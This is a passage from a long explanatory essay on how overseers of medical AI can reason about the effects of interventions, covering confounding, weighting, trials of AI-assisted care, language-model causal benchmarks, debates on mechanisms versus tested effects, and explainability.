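| Severe | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 17 (17%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

The bottom row makes the drug look useless, although it halves the risk of death in both severe and mild cases. *Standardisation* corrects this by applying the death rates with and without the drug to the same mix of patients. Half of the 200 patients are severe, so

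risk if everyone took the drug = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%

risk if nobody took it = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

In general, with X for the facts that divide patients into groups,

P(Y | do(A = a)) = sum over all groups x of P(Y | A = a, X = x) × P(X = x)

A doctor treating one patient can skip the averaging. A severe patient has a 40% risk of dying without the drug and a 20% risk with it. An ordinary risk model given each patient's severity but not their treatment would predict 24%, the death rate among all 100 severe patients. That figure is their risk under usual care, so it doesn't help the doctor decide whether to prescribe the drug.

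*Inverse probability weighting* gives the same averages. It weights each patient by 1 divided by their probability of getting the treatment they got. Doctors treated 80% of severe patients, so each treated severe patient counts as 1 / 0.8, or 1.25 patients. They treated 20% of mild patients, so each treated mild patient counts as 1 / 0.2, or 5. The 17 deaths among treated patients, 16 severe and 1 mild, become 16 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 25 deaths among 200 patients, which is 12.5% again.

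Real records contain hundreds of facts about each patient, so researchers need a model to estimate the death rates in the table. The model that predicts outcomes best may be the wrong one to use. Doutreligne and Varoquaux (*How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference*, 2025) simulated a treatment that mainly helped very sick patients. A flexible machine-learning model predicted deaths better than a simple linear one but estimated the treatment's effect worse. Few of the sickest patients had gone untreated, so the flexible model's errors on those few barely changed its overall accuracy, but they did affect its estimate of the difference between treated and untreated risk.

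Doutreligne and Varoquaux compared several ways of choosing between models, using simulations and three health datasets. Ordinary squared error did worst. The best on average was a measure called the R-risk:

R-risk = average of [(Y − m) − (A − e) × τ]²

Here A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, m is the outcome expected from the patient's facts alone, e is the probability that such a patient gets the treatment, and τ is the model's estimate of the effect. For the severe patients in the table, m is a 24% death rate and e is 0.8. The actual death rate was 4 percentage points below m among treated patients and 16 points above it among untreated patients. An effect of −20 points accounts for both gaps, since (1 − 0.8) × −20 = −4 and (0 − 0.8) × −20 = 16, while an estimated effect of zero would predict no gap in either group.

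### What the records can't confirm

Standardisation works in this example because severity is the only thing that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. This is the assumption of *no unmeasured confounding*, also called exchangeability. Suppose instead that doctors avoided giving the drug to frail patients, but nobody recorded frailty. Among severe cases, frail patients die 50% of the time and others 10%, with or without the drug. If a quarter of the treated severe patients are frail and three quarters of the untreated ones are, 20% of the treated patients die and 40% of the untreated. These death rates match the table, even though the drug now has no effect on severe cases.

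No test on these records could tell the two situations apart. Van Geloven and colleagues say that the only way to check an assumption about what influenced treatment is to ask the people who made the decisions. Even they may not remember every reason. The assumption is also harder to satisfy when doctors keep adjusting treatment as a patient's condition changes.

Standardisation also needs *positivity*, which means that patients of every kind sometimes get each treatment. Analysts can roughly check this assumption by counting how many patients of each kind got each treatment. If doctors had treated every severe patient, the table would have no death rate for untreated severe cases. A model would still produce a number, but only by extrapolating from mild cases.

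The treatment must also be well defined, an assumption called *consistency*. "Lower your blood pressure" could mean exercising more or eating less salt, and these may affect the heart differently even if blood pressure falls by the same amount. Researchers can compare the two if the records show which one each patient did, but they can't tell which produced the benefit from the fall in blood pressure alone.

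Randomising the treatment deals with confounding and positivity, but trials can be small and short and may exclude many kinds of patient (Keogh and Van Geloven, 2024, *Prediction Under Interventions*). *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) covers 13 studies, which took two general approaches. Three added treatment effects from trials to a risk model, which assumes that the effects carry over to the patients in question. The other ten estimated both the risks and the effects from observational data, which usually requires all three assumptions above.

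### Changing the model's input instead of the patient

A doctor can't find out what losing weight would do for a patient by entering a lower body mass index into QRISK and seeing how far the risk falls. The model has learned how thinner people differ from heavier ones, and they differ in many ways besides weight. Sperrin and colleagues call this use of the model "clearly wrong" but suspect that it is widespread.

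Lin, Poppe and colleagues tested the shortcut on the records of 453,451 people in New Zealand, using a model that predicts cardiovascular disease within five years. They compared its estimates with those from inverse probability weighting and from published research, mostly reviews of trials. The figures are relative risks, so a number below 1 means the change lowers the risk.

| Change | Changing the model's input | Weighting the records | Published research |
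|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Starting blood pressure drugs | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Starting cholesterol drugs | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

For blood pressure drugs, the shortcut gets the direction of the effect wrong. The 1.12 comes from entering both that the patient takes the drugs and that their systolic pressure has fallen to 130. If only the drug entry changes, the relative risk is 1.41 (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 1.52). As with the New Zealand woman, the likely reason is that people on these drugs tend to have a history of high blood pressure. Changing only the drug entry also holds blood pressure constant, which leaves out the main way the drugs help.

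A typical patient in this part of the study had a five-year risk of 3.9%. With the drugs, the predicted risk was 3.9% using the shortcut, 4.5% using weighting and 2.9% using published research. A doctor who relied on either of the first two figures would see no reason to prescribe the drugs.

Weighting was meant to solve this problem, but Lin, Poppe and colleagues think it almost certainly missed some confounding. Chance may also have contributed, because the confidence interval for the weighted estimate (0.69 to 1.62) includes the published 0.73. The weighting analysis could use only the 110,250 people who came back within two years, and it adjusted for who returned.

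The three methods agree fairly well on smoking, perhaps because the risk model already includes most of the confounders. But a doctor would have needed evidence from outside the model to know that they could trust its answer about smoking and not its answer about blood pressure drugs.

Adding a trial's result to a risk model can also go wrong at a follow-up visit, by counting the drugs' benefit twice. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk at a blood pressure of 140, and drugs reduce the risk to 7.3%. At the next visit, the patient's blood pressure has fallen to 130. The model gives an 8% risk at that pressure, which already includes the benefit of the reduction. It then multiplies the 8% by 0.73 because the patient takes the drugs, and gets 5.8%.

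Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, studied this problem in the records of 4 million British patients. Their solution is to keep entering 140, the last reading before the drugs. Their model can also handle interventions missing from the records, such as diets, by estimating what each one does to blood pressure and other risk factors. This assumes that if two interventions lower blood pressure equally, they prevent the same amount of disease by doing so.

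Forcing a model to use causal effects made its predictions less accurate. Sperrin and colleagues therefore used an ordinary model to estimate each person's starting risk and applied causal effects only to later changes. The average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points.

### Checking predictions when each patient has only one outcome

We can't observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug. Checking predictions of untreated risk against the patients who went untreated can make a good model look bad. Suppose all 200 patients in the table are the same age, and a model that uses only age predicts a 25% risk of death for each of them without the drug. That prediction is correct on average for the 200, but only 16% of the untreated patients died, because doctors had mostly left mild cases untreated.

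Keogh and Van Geloven use weighting here too. Each untreated severe patient counts as 5 and each untreated mild patient as 1.25, which gives 8 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 50 deaths among 200 patients, or 25%. For treatments that continue over time, they stop following a patient who departs from the plan and give more weight to similar patients who keep to it. They can then estimate calibration and discrimination as if everyone had kept to the plan. A review they cite found that none of 13 studies of such predictions had assessed how well the predictions performed.

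The weights depend on the same assumptions as the predictions. If doctors had been choosing whom to treat by frailty without recording it, a model that predicted 40% without the drug and 20% with it for severe patients would pass this check, even though the drug did nothing for them. Sperrin and colleagues describe a similar circularity in the statin method. Its developers tested the predictions against survival times that they had adjusted using the same assumed effect of statins. The test therefore couldn't check the assumed effect, and it could check the predicted risks only if that effect was right.

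A randomised trial of the drug can test both predictions. Researchers can compare the predicted untreated risks with deaths in the control group, and the predicted treated risks with deaths in the treatment group. If the model predicts that the drug lowers the risk of death by 20 percentage points for severely ill patients and 5 for mildly ill ones, the trial should find differences of about those sizes.

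### Randomising access to the AI

A hospital can run a trial of the AI's advice, rather than of a drug, by randomising which doctors see it. Liu, Raji and colleagues argue that introducing a prediction tool is an intervention because it changes how people make decisions. The trial estimates how giving doctors access to the tool affects patients, including when doctors ignore or misunderstand its advice. Nobody needs to know why doctors chose each treatment.

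But such a trial tests the AI, the staff and the available treatments together. If patients do no better, the advice might be bad, or nobody might have followed it. Liu, Raji and colleagues mention a large pilot that randomly gave some caseworkers a tool recommending the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so their clients' results could show little about whether the recommendations were good. If following a tool's advice raised employment by 10 percentage points, but the tool changed only one decision in ten, the average gain would be 1 point, which a trial could easily miss.

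Even if patients do better, the trial doesn't show which of the doctors' actions helped, as with the Taiwanese ECG alerts. Finding that out would require randomising those actions as well.

The trial also tests only the version of the AI that doctors used. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) examines how to estimate a new model's effect from an old model's trial. It assumes, among other things, that correct predictions do no harm. It also assumes that people trust a model more when it performs better, and that this trust improves outcomes when the model is right and worsens them when it is wrong. The first assumption would fail at the cancer centre in the earlier example, where predictions of early death led doctors to withdraw a treatment that worked. A hospital that updates its AI may therefore need a new trial.

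### Asking a language model

Language models are trained on text about many experiments, so an overseer might ask one what a drug would do. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested this approach with a benchmark built from 7,207 registered drug trials. Each model predicted the difference in outcome between the treatment and comparison groups, once with the drug's name and description and once without them.

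interventional skill = 1 − (squared error with the drug shown / squared error with the drug hidden)

A score of 0 means that knowing the drug didn't improve the predictions, and random variation in the trials limits even a perfect model to about 0.82. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.31), and two smaller language models scored 0.08. A conventional model trained on earlier trials showed no skill on this measure, although it predicted results better than a guess based on the average trial.

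Claude's predictions had 57% less squared error than that guess, and 46% less when it didn't know the drug. Most of its accuracy came from other information, such as the disease, the outcome measured and the type of comparison. The difference between the two figures understates what Claude knows about drugs, because the rest of a trial's description often gives away the type of drug. The ranges Claude gave as 90% likely to contain the true result did so only 70% of the time.

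Some of this skill could be memory of published results. Koyun tested one of the smaller models on trials that finished after its training data ended. It scored 0.01, but the interval, from −0.10 to 0.12, is too wide to show whether the model had relied on memory. Koyun could not run this check on Claude Sonnet 5 because every trial in the test was too old.

Medical knowledge may not be enough to answer what-if questions about individual cases either. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six language models had to make a small, medically plausible change to a patient's case so that a specified different answer became correct. Only 25% of 900 attempts succeeded. The most common failure was a plausible change that did not alter the correct answer.

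A language model can also analyse data instead of relying on what it has read. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) gave seven models synthetic datasets and asked them to write code to estimate a causal effect. Of the 426 analyses that ran without an error, 9.4% gave an estimate more than 50% away from the reference answer, and another 6.1% gave no usable estimate. An overseer who checked only that the code ran would have accepted these failures. With a stricter tolerance of 10%, the total failure rate was 27.2%.

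Some models do well when someone else has worked out what to ask. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) let models experiment on simulated systems before answering specific causal questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all of the basic questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96%, but GPT-6.1 Sol got only 66% and GPT-6 Astra 62%.

In a harder test, a simulated system such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward was failing. Each model had 15 experiments to find which of about 25 controls would fix it, and also had to explain the cause. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in less than 4%, despite its high score on the questions.

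The models did especially badly when a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another, the situation that worries Krishnadas and colleagues in psychiatry. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in only 6% of these cases, and the other two leading models found none. Across all the systems, models that tried a working fix almost always recommended it, so the models' main weakness was choosing which experiments to run.

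## Whether a tested effect is enough or a mechanism is needed

Some philosophers and doctors think an overseer who knows from a trial that an action works doesn't need to know how it works. They think the same standard should apply to AI systems whose workings nobody understands. Others reply that someone who doesn't know the mechanism can't tell where the action will stop working.

### The argument for relying on tests

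In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that hospitals shouldn't require AI systems to be explainable. He thinks people who demand this have in mind someone like a structural engineer, who can justify every choice in the design of a bridge because engineers know nearly all the causes that make bridges stand or fall.

London's first premise is that medicine has never required doctors to know how a treatment works before using it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too, since they adjust treatments for age or other illnesses in ways they may struggle to explain.

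He then argues that theories of why a treatment should work are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. More of them developed lung cancer and died than in the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use.

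A good trial measures a treatment's results directly, so it can correctly show whether the treatment works even if the theory behind it is wrong. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, tested reliability should matter more than explanation, and that patients suffer if hospitals choose a less accurate system because it is easier to understand. He would restrict each system to the tasks on which it has passed tests, and compare it with usual care in trials.

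The analogy with drugs is limited, though. Doctors can rely on lithium because trials measured what happens to patients who take it, but developers usually test only an AI system's predictions, which doesn't show that patients benefit when doctors act on them. The Taiwanese trial of ECG alerts is closer to a drug trial. London himself says that how to improve patients' outcomes is a separate causal question, which a purely predictive system shouldn't be expected to answer.

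### The heart drugs that raised mortality

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard example of a plausible mechanism misleading doctors. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start too early in the heart's main pumping chambers. These can turn into a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would prevent sudden deaths.

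CAST began in 1987. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, and only then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) advises against both drugs for patients like these, even though the drugs may suppress the extra beats at first.

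So the drugs did reduce extra beats, the first step in the supposed mechanism, and the researchers had confirmed this in every patient. The mistake was to assume that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, conclude that the drugs activated another mechanism that nobody had suspected. As with the blood pressure drug that may also strain the kidneys, someone had to measure the net effect to discover the harm. The trial's researchers could stop giving the drugs even though they didn't know why the drugs killed people.

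The philosopher Bennett Holman instead sees CAST as partly a case of companies making a disputed mechanism look settled. As Leefmann (2021) recounts in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, cardiologists had disagreed about the theory from the start. Bernard Lown, one of its most respected supporters, thought that only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. But the American drug regulator and the manufacturers held a conference to decide what evidence the drugs would need for approval. Its chairman, who had industry support, discouraged criticism of the theory, and the regulator agreed to accept evidence that the drugs suppressed extra beats in place of evidence about survival.

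Holman's history weakens CAST as evidence against mechanisms in general, because the evidence for the crucial step was never strong. But companies will always have reasons to oversell a mechanism, and a trial that counts deaths is harder to oversell. Better evidence for a mechanism also doesn't fully protect against false predictions. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* gives the example of oestrogen, which researchers wrongly expected to reduce deaths from heart disease by lowering fats in the blood.

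### What it takes to establish a cause

The best-known defence of requiring a mechanism is the Russo-Williamson thesis, which the philosophers Russo and Williamson (2007) proposed in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*. In its later wording, establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires establishing that the cause and effect are correlated after accounting for possible confounders, and that some mechanism links them and can explain the correlation.

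The second requirement exists because a correlation can arise in many ways. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson, 2019) lists a dozen explanations besides the treatment causing the outcome. Some are familiar, such as chance and confounding, but others are easier to miss. For example, staff may measure the outcome differently in treated patients, or researchers may measure so many outcomes that one is bound to show a difference.

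One of his examples is mobile phones. The largest study of phones and cancer found a correlation between the highest levels of call time and certain cancers, and another large study, in Sweden, confirmed the correlation. But the International Agency for Research on Cancer found only weak evidence of any mechanism by which phones could cause cancer. The agency therefore considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, but did not rule out that phones caused the cancers.

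Randomised trials also need this kind of check, though less often. *The EBM+ movement* (Wilde, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which patients did better on homeopathic remedies than on placebo. Few scientists concluded that the remedies work, because no credible mechanism links them to recovery, and flaws in the trials are a more likely explanation.

Williamson insists that the thesis requires only evidence that a mechanism *exists*, not knowledge of its details, so it contradicts London less directly than it seems to. According to Wilde, enough good trials with a large enough effect can provide that evidence on their own, if nothing else could plausibly explain the result. Lithium therefore isn't a counterexample to the thesis. Jeremy Howick, one of the thesis's main critics, argues in *Exposing the Vanities-and a Qualified Defense-of Mechanistic Reasoning* that nobody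 needs to reason from mechanisms when high-quality controlled studies are available. The two sides hardly differ in practice when the trials are large, well run and consistent. They differ over small or possibly biased studies, where laboratory knowledge could be decisive.

Williamson also distinguishes establishing a causal claim from acting on it. It can be sensible to act before anyone has established that the action works, if the action has little downside or doing nothing could cause serious harm. An overseer who must decide tonight about a patient with a 40% risk of death is often in that position, so the thesis can't serve as a rule for when to follow AI advice.

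### Taking an effect to a new place

Knowing the mechanism matters more when someone wants to use a result outside the setting that produced it. A nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, gave extra food, health care and advice to young children and to pregnant and nursing women. According to Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months, and a second phase of the programme cut it by 44% over five years.

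A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect. The children's bodies presumably responded to food the same way, but less of the food reached them, because families often shared it or used it instead of ordinary meals. The project also taught mothers about nutrition, but in rural Bangladesh men do the shopping, and a woman who lives with her mother-in-law often doesn't decide what her children eat.

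Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when researchers can calculate an effect for a new setting from an experiment somewhere else, a problem they call *transportability*. They draw a causal graph and mark every variable that might respond differently to its causes in the new setting. Researchers must measure the marked relationships again, but can reuse the rest. Let X be offering a family extra food, Z whether the child eats it, and Y severe malnutrition. If the two places differ only in what families do with the food, and nothing else influences both Z and Y, then

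P*(Y | do(X)) = sum over z of P(Y | do(X), Z = z) × P*(Z = z | do(X))

where the asterisk means "in the new place".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of children are severely malnourished without the programme, and that eating the extra food cuts this to 10%. If 90% of children in the first location eat it, the rate falls to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. If only 10% of children in the second location eat it, the rate falls to 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 19%. With a small pilot, the organisers could find out within weeks how many children eat the food, long before they could measure a change in malnutrition, but they would have to know that this was the step to check.

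The philosopher Daniel Steel calls one problem with this approach the *extrapolator's circle*. To know that a mechanism works the same way in the new setting, researchers must study it there, but if they already understand how the treatment works there, they don't need the original study. Steel's answer is to compare only the steps most likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, is much more likely to cause cancer in rats than in mice. Researchers found that mice neutralise it efficiently at a late stage of metabolism, while rats and humans don't, so rats are the better guide to its danger for people.

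Howick and colleagues reply that these comparisons all relied on human data, which made the animal studies redundant. That seems too strong, because the human data showed that people lack the mouse's defence but did not show how much cancer the poison causes. Similarly, a pilot in Bangladesh would have shown who eats the food but not how eating it affects a child's weight, which the organisers could have learned from Tamil Nadu.

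Their other warning is harder to answer because it concerns steps nobody thinks to check. They imagine consultants who correctly diagnose why the first plan in Bangladesh failed and arrange to hand the food directly to mothers. The consultants don't foresee that husbands and mothers-in-law will resent being bypassed and become abusive.

### When the trial excluded the patients in question

Knowing the mechanism can at least show that a result may not hold elsewhere. Benoxaprofen, a drug for joint and muscle pain, worked well in trials on people aged 18 to 65. When doctors began to prescribe it routinely, it killed a significant number of elderly patients. The liver breaks benoxaprofen down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so Howick and colleagues think doctors should have suspected the danger. Reweighting the trials' results to match an older population would not have revealed it,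 because the trials included no elderly patients.

The same problem later arose in reverse with CAST's own result, which Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* that doctors have applied far too widely. Most of the trial's patients had suffered a heart attack within the previous 30 days, and only about a fifth had a normally strong heartbeat. Yet for more than three decades doctors have avoided flecainide in people with almost any structural heart disease, including many kinds that the trial never studied.

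Cardiologists now have a better idea of why flecainide was dangerous. It slows the electrical signals that make the heart contract. In heart muscle that is short of blood, this can let a signal loop back repeatedly, setting off another beat each time. If that is right, the drug should be less dangerous for people with stable disease and a good blood supply to the heart muscle.

The evidence fits this account, but it is weak. In a large group of American patients, those with blocked arteries did worse on drugs of flecainide's type than on sotalol, another rhythm drug (hazard ratio 3.80, 95% confidence interval 1.67 to 8.67). Selected patients with milder artery disease had no increase in deaths. Doctors chose who got which drug, so confounding could explain much of this, and Karakasis and colleagues say the findings aren't enough to change practice. The mechanism shows which patients would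 be worth studying in a new trial, but skipping that trial would be rash after what happened in CAST.

### Actions that nobody has tested

Trials will never cover everything an overseer might do. Ten drugs, for example, form 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations of two or more. A doctor has to predict the effect of an untested combination by reasoning from what each drug does in the body.

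St John's wort, a herbal remedy, shows that predicting from a mechanism can be useful but can also fail. In laboratory studies it increases the activity of a group of enzymes that break down about half of all known drugs, so a doctor can expect it to weaken many medicines that nobody has tested with it. But Howick and colleagues mention a clinical study in which the herb did not lower the levels of certain steroids that these enzymes break down, presumably because the body compensated.

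Knowing the steps between an action and its effect also gives an overseer more ways to intervene. An overseer who knows only that the project in Bangladesh failed can abandon it or spend more on it, but one who knows that the food isn't reaching the children can feed them at a clinic instead.

Knowing the mechanism can also help an overseer foresee that a reliable pattern is about to stop holding. A doctor who knew why so few pneumonia patients with asthma died could predict what would happen if hospitals started sending them home, but someone who knew only how accurate the pneumonia models had been could not.

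In all of these cases, a theory about a mechanism is a safer reason for caution than for approval. A doctor who withholds a drug because of a mistaken theory about the liver leaves some patients without a useful treatment until somebody tests it. But if doctors prescribe a drug widely because of a mistaken theory about the heart, as they did before CAST, patients may die for years before anyone notices. When nobody can test an action in time, such as an emergency measure against a new disease, an overseer may have only reasoning from mechanisms to rely on.

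### Explaining a prediction

The debate about "explainable AI" often confuses explaining why patients die with explaining why a model predicted that a patient would die. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that researchers in the field generally use "explanation" in the second sense, to mean an account of how a model works rather than how the world works.

In the earlier example of the blood substance and kidney failure, a correct explanation of the model's prediction doesn't show whether filtering the blood would help. The model predicts an 80% risk of kidney failure for patients with a high level of the substance, and the average risk is 50%. Shapley values, a popular method, explain a prediction by dividing the difference between it and the average prediction among the model's inputs. The substance is this model's only input, so its Shapley value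 is the full 30 percentage points. This explanation of the prediction is correct and complete, but it is the same whichever of the three causal structures produced the records, and filtering the blood would help under only one of them.

Replacing an opaque model with a simple one doesn't solve this. This model has only one rule, and someone could know it and still not know whether to filter the blood. London worries that readable models may even make matters worse, because people may be tempted to treat a plausible association as a way to change the outcome.

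Explanations of complex models often describe the models poorly. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offered "false hope" to doctors making decisions about individual patients. A typical method colours the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model. But the coloured area may contain both signs of disease and irrelevant detail, and the colours don't show which mattered. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model was influenced by whatever a good doctor would have looked at. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended testing models thoroughly instead, and warned against requiring explanations for AI used in clinics.

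One reply is that whether patients benefit depends on more than accuracy. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that preferring interpretable systems may be, in London's phrase, a "lethal prejudice". They point out that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. If so, the more accurate system might save fewer lives because fewer doctors would use it. A trial that gave some doctors each system could test this claim, since it is about how doctors behave.

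*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, by Afroogh, Ghassemi and many others, takes the criticism further. Many methods explain an opaque model by building a simpler one that imitates it. If the imitation were perfectly faithful, people would understand the original, and it would no longer be a black box. Otherwise the explanation is wrong somewhere, and users may not know where. Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify systems' predictions against real outcomes instead, though they accept that explanations can help engineers find faults. The dilemma is less damaging than it looks, since an imperfect explanation can still be useful. But a doctor needs some idea of where the explanation is wrong, which these methods rarely provide.

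Other researchers hope to do better by studying a model's internal workings directly. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that two models can behave identically in every test while one reasons soundly and the other relies on a shortcut. Knowing which model relies on the shortcut would let people predict failures. But Lee, Liu and colleagues find that many current methods fall short of this. They imagine a translation model trained on texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A unit inside the model that responds to male doctors could be tracking either sex or profession, and no text of that kind could reveal which.

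The difference between observing and intervening matters inside a model too. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. Finding an internal pattern that predicts refusals does not prove that the pattern causes them. To show that it does, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the refusals change, and even then the result may hold only for the kinds of request they tried.

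If researchers could trace every step by which a model arrived at a 40% risk of death, an overseer could check whether the model relied on something irrelevant, as the image classifiers relied on the colour of the ink. But the overseer still couldn't tell from those steps which antibiotic to give, unless the model had learned what antibiotics do.

### Whether accurate models contain mechanisms

Some models may have learned how the systems they predict work. A model that predicts very well must have learned something about the world, and one might hope that the easiest way to predict a system is to discover how it works.

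Prediction doesn't always require knowing the mechanism. *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (Sanjuán, 2020) describes a learning system that forecast a chaotic process, where tiny differences quickly grow large. The system used only past data, without the equations that govern the process, and made useful forecasts about eight times as far ahead as earlier methods. When the researchers combined it with a conventional model based on equations, the forecasts reached 50% further ahead. So the equations provided useful information that the system had not extracted from the data.

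In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested the idea more directly, drawing on the history of astronomy. Kepler's laws describe the paths of the planets, while Newton's law of gravity explains those paths by a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force acting on a planet, which should be easy for a model that had already learned Newton's law.

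When the researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces, they got a meaningless expression instead of Newton's law, and a different one for different samples of solar systems. The network seemed to have learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits and little else.

This result shows that near-perfect predictions are poor evidence that a model has found the mechanism. But it comes from one small network trained on one kind of data, so AI systems in general may still be able to learn physical laws. The network may also have contained information about gravity in a form that the extra training failed to bring out.

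In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a theorem that supports the opposite view. It states that an agent, meaning a system that makes decisions, must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings if it has low *regret* across a large enough range of changed conditions. Regret is how much worse the agent's decisions turn out on average than the best ones available. The lower the regret, the more accurate the model, and an agent with no regret must have learned the true causal model.

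The proof works by recovering the causal model from the agent's choices. A simplified version is possible with the blood substance. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether a patient's kidneys will fail. Someone tells it that, with probability q, a nurse will raise the level of the substance, and that otherwise the patient will get a treatment that always prevents kidney failure. The chance of kidney failure is then

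q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1))

and the agent should bet on failure whenever this exceeds one half. If the substance is a poison, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 80%, so a good agent starts betting on failure once q passes 62.5%. If a hidden infection is to blame, it is 50%, and the agent never gains by betting on failure. By watching where the agent changes its bet, an observer can calculate what it has learned about the effect of the substance. An agent that knew only the associations would have no way to choose the right switching point.

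The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must be told what has changed, and the changes must include interventions on all the variables that matter to its payoff. The basic version also covers only decisions that don't influence those variables. It would apply to someone betting on a patient's kidney function, but not to a doctor whose treatment affects it.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the orbit experiment, because that network only had to predict more orbits of the same kind. Likewise, the theorem gives no reason to expect that a mortality model trained and tested on one hospital's ordinary records has learned what any treatment would do. By contrast, an AI system that gave good advice through many deliberate changes in treatment would have to have learned a network of causes and effects with the right probabilities. But Williamson argues that a mechanism usually involves more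 than such a network, including how the mechanism's parts fit together in space and time. For example, the arrangement of the heart's chambers is part of how the heart pumps blood.

Philosophers disagree about whether to call any of this understanding. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes a modest standard, by which a system understands a property of its subject if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, connects reliably to the subject and supports good predictions. Freeborn thinks neural networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", meaning that it consists of many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. The orbit network fits that description well. Freeborn doesn't claim that his standard is enough for causal explanation, so a system could meet it with predictive understanding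 alone.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks people can gain understanding from a model they can't see into. In her view, the main obstacle is usually a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, which she calls *link uncertainty*, rather than the model's opacity. She compares two image classifiers. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Dermatologists already have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the classifier can add to their understanding of which moles are dangerous. The other was trained to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its developers suggested that hormones before birth explained its success. There is little independent evidence for that link, and the classifier may have relied on grooming or the style of the photographs. If Sullivan is right,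 supporting the hormone theory would take evidence about hormones and faces, and even a complete account of the classifier's internal workings would not be enough.

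## What an overseer must know and be able to do

An overseer can intervene on an AI system's advice or on the outcome. A doctor who rejects the system's recommendation to send a patient home has intervened on the advice, but whether the patient does better depends on what the hospital does instead.

Laws on AI mostly give overseers power over the AI's advice, such as a right to override it or a button that stops the system. Rejecting advice can have worse consequences than following it, so overseers may need to do more than notice when the AI is wrong, even though using this power seems to take less knowledge than treating a patient.

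### Why an override is an action

Suppose an AI system recommends action a, and the overseer would do b after rejecting it. Here b might be another treatment, a further test or nothing at all. Then

value of overriding = average payoff under do(b) − average payoff under do(a)

where both averages are for cases that look like this one to the overseer, and the payoff includes side effects and costs. The overseer should override if the difference is positive. Both terms are interventional predictions, so a forecast of what happens under usual practice generally provides neither. Following the advice doesn't avoid the comparison, since it means choosing a over b.

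An overseer who finds a mistake in the AI's output must still work out whether it changes the decision. Suppose a drug is worth giving to anyone whose risk of death without it is above 8%. If a model predicts a 40% risk and the true risk is 20%, the model is badly wrong, but the patient should still get the drug. The pneumonia models were the opposite case. They were right that patients with asthma rarely died, but a doctor would still have been right to override a recommendation to send one home.

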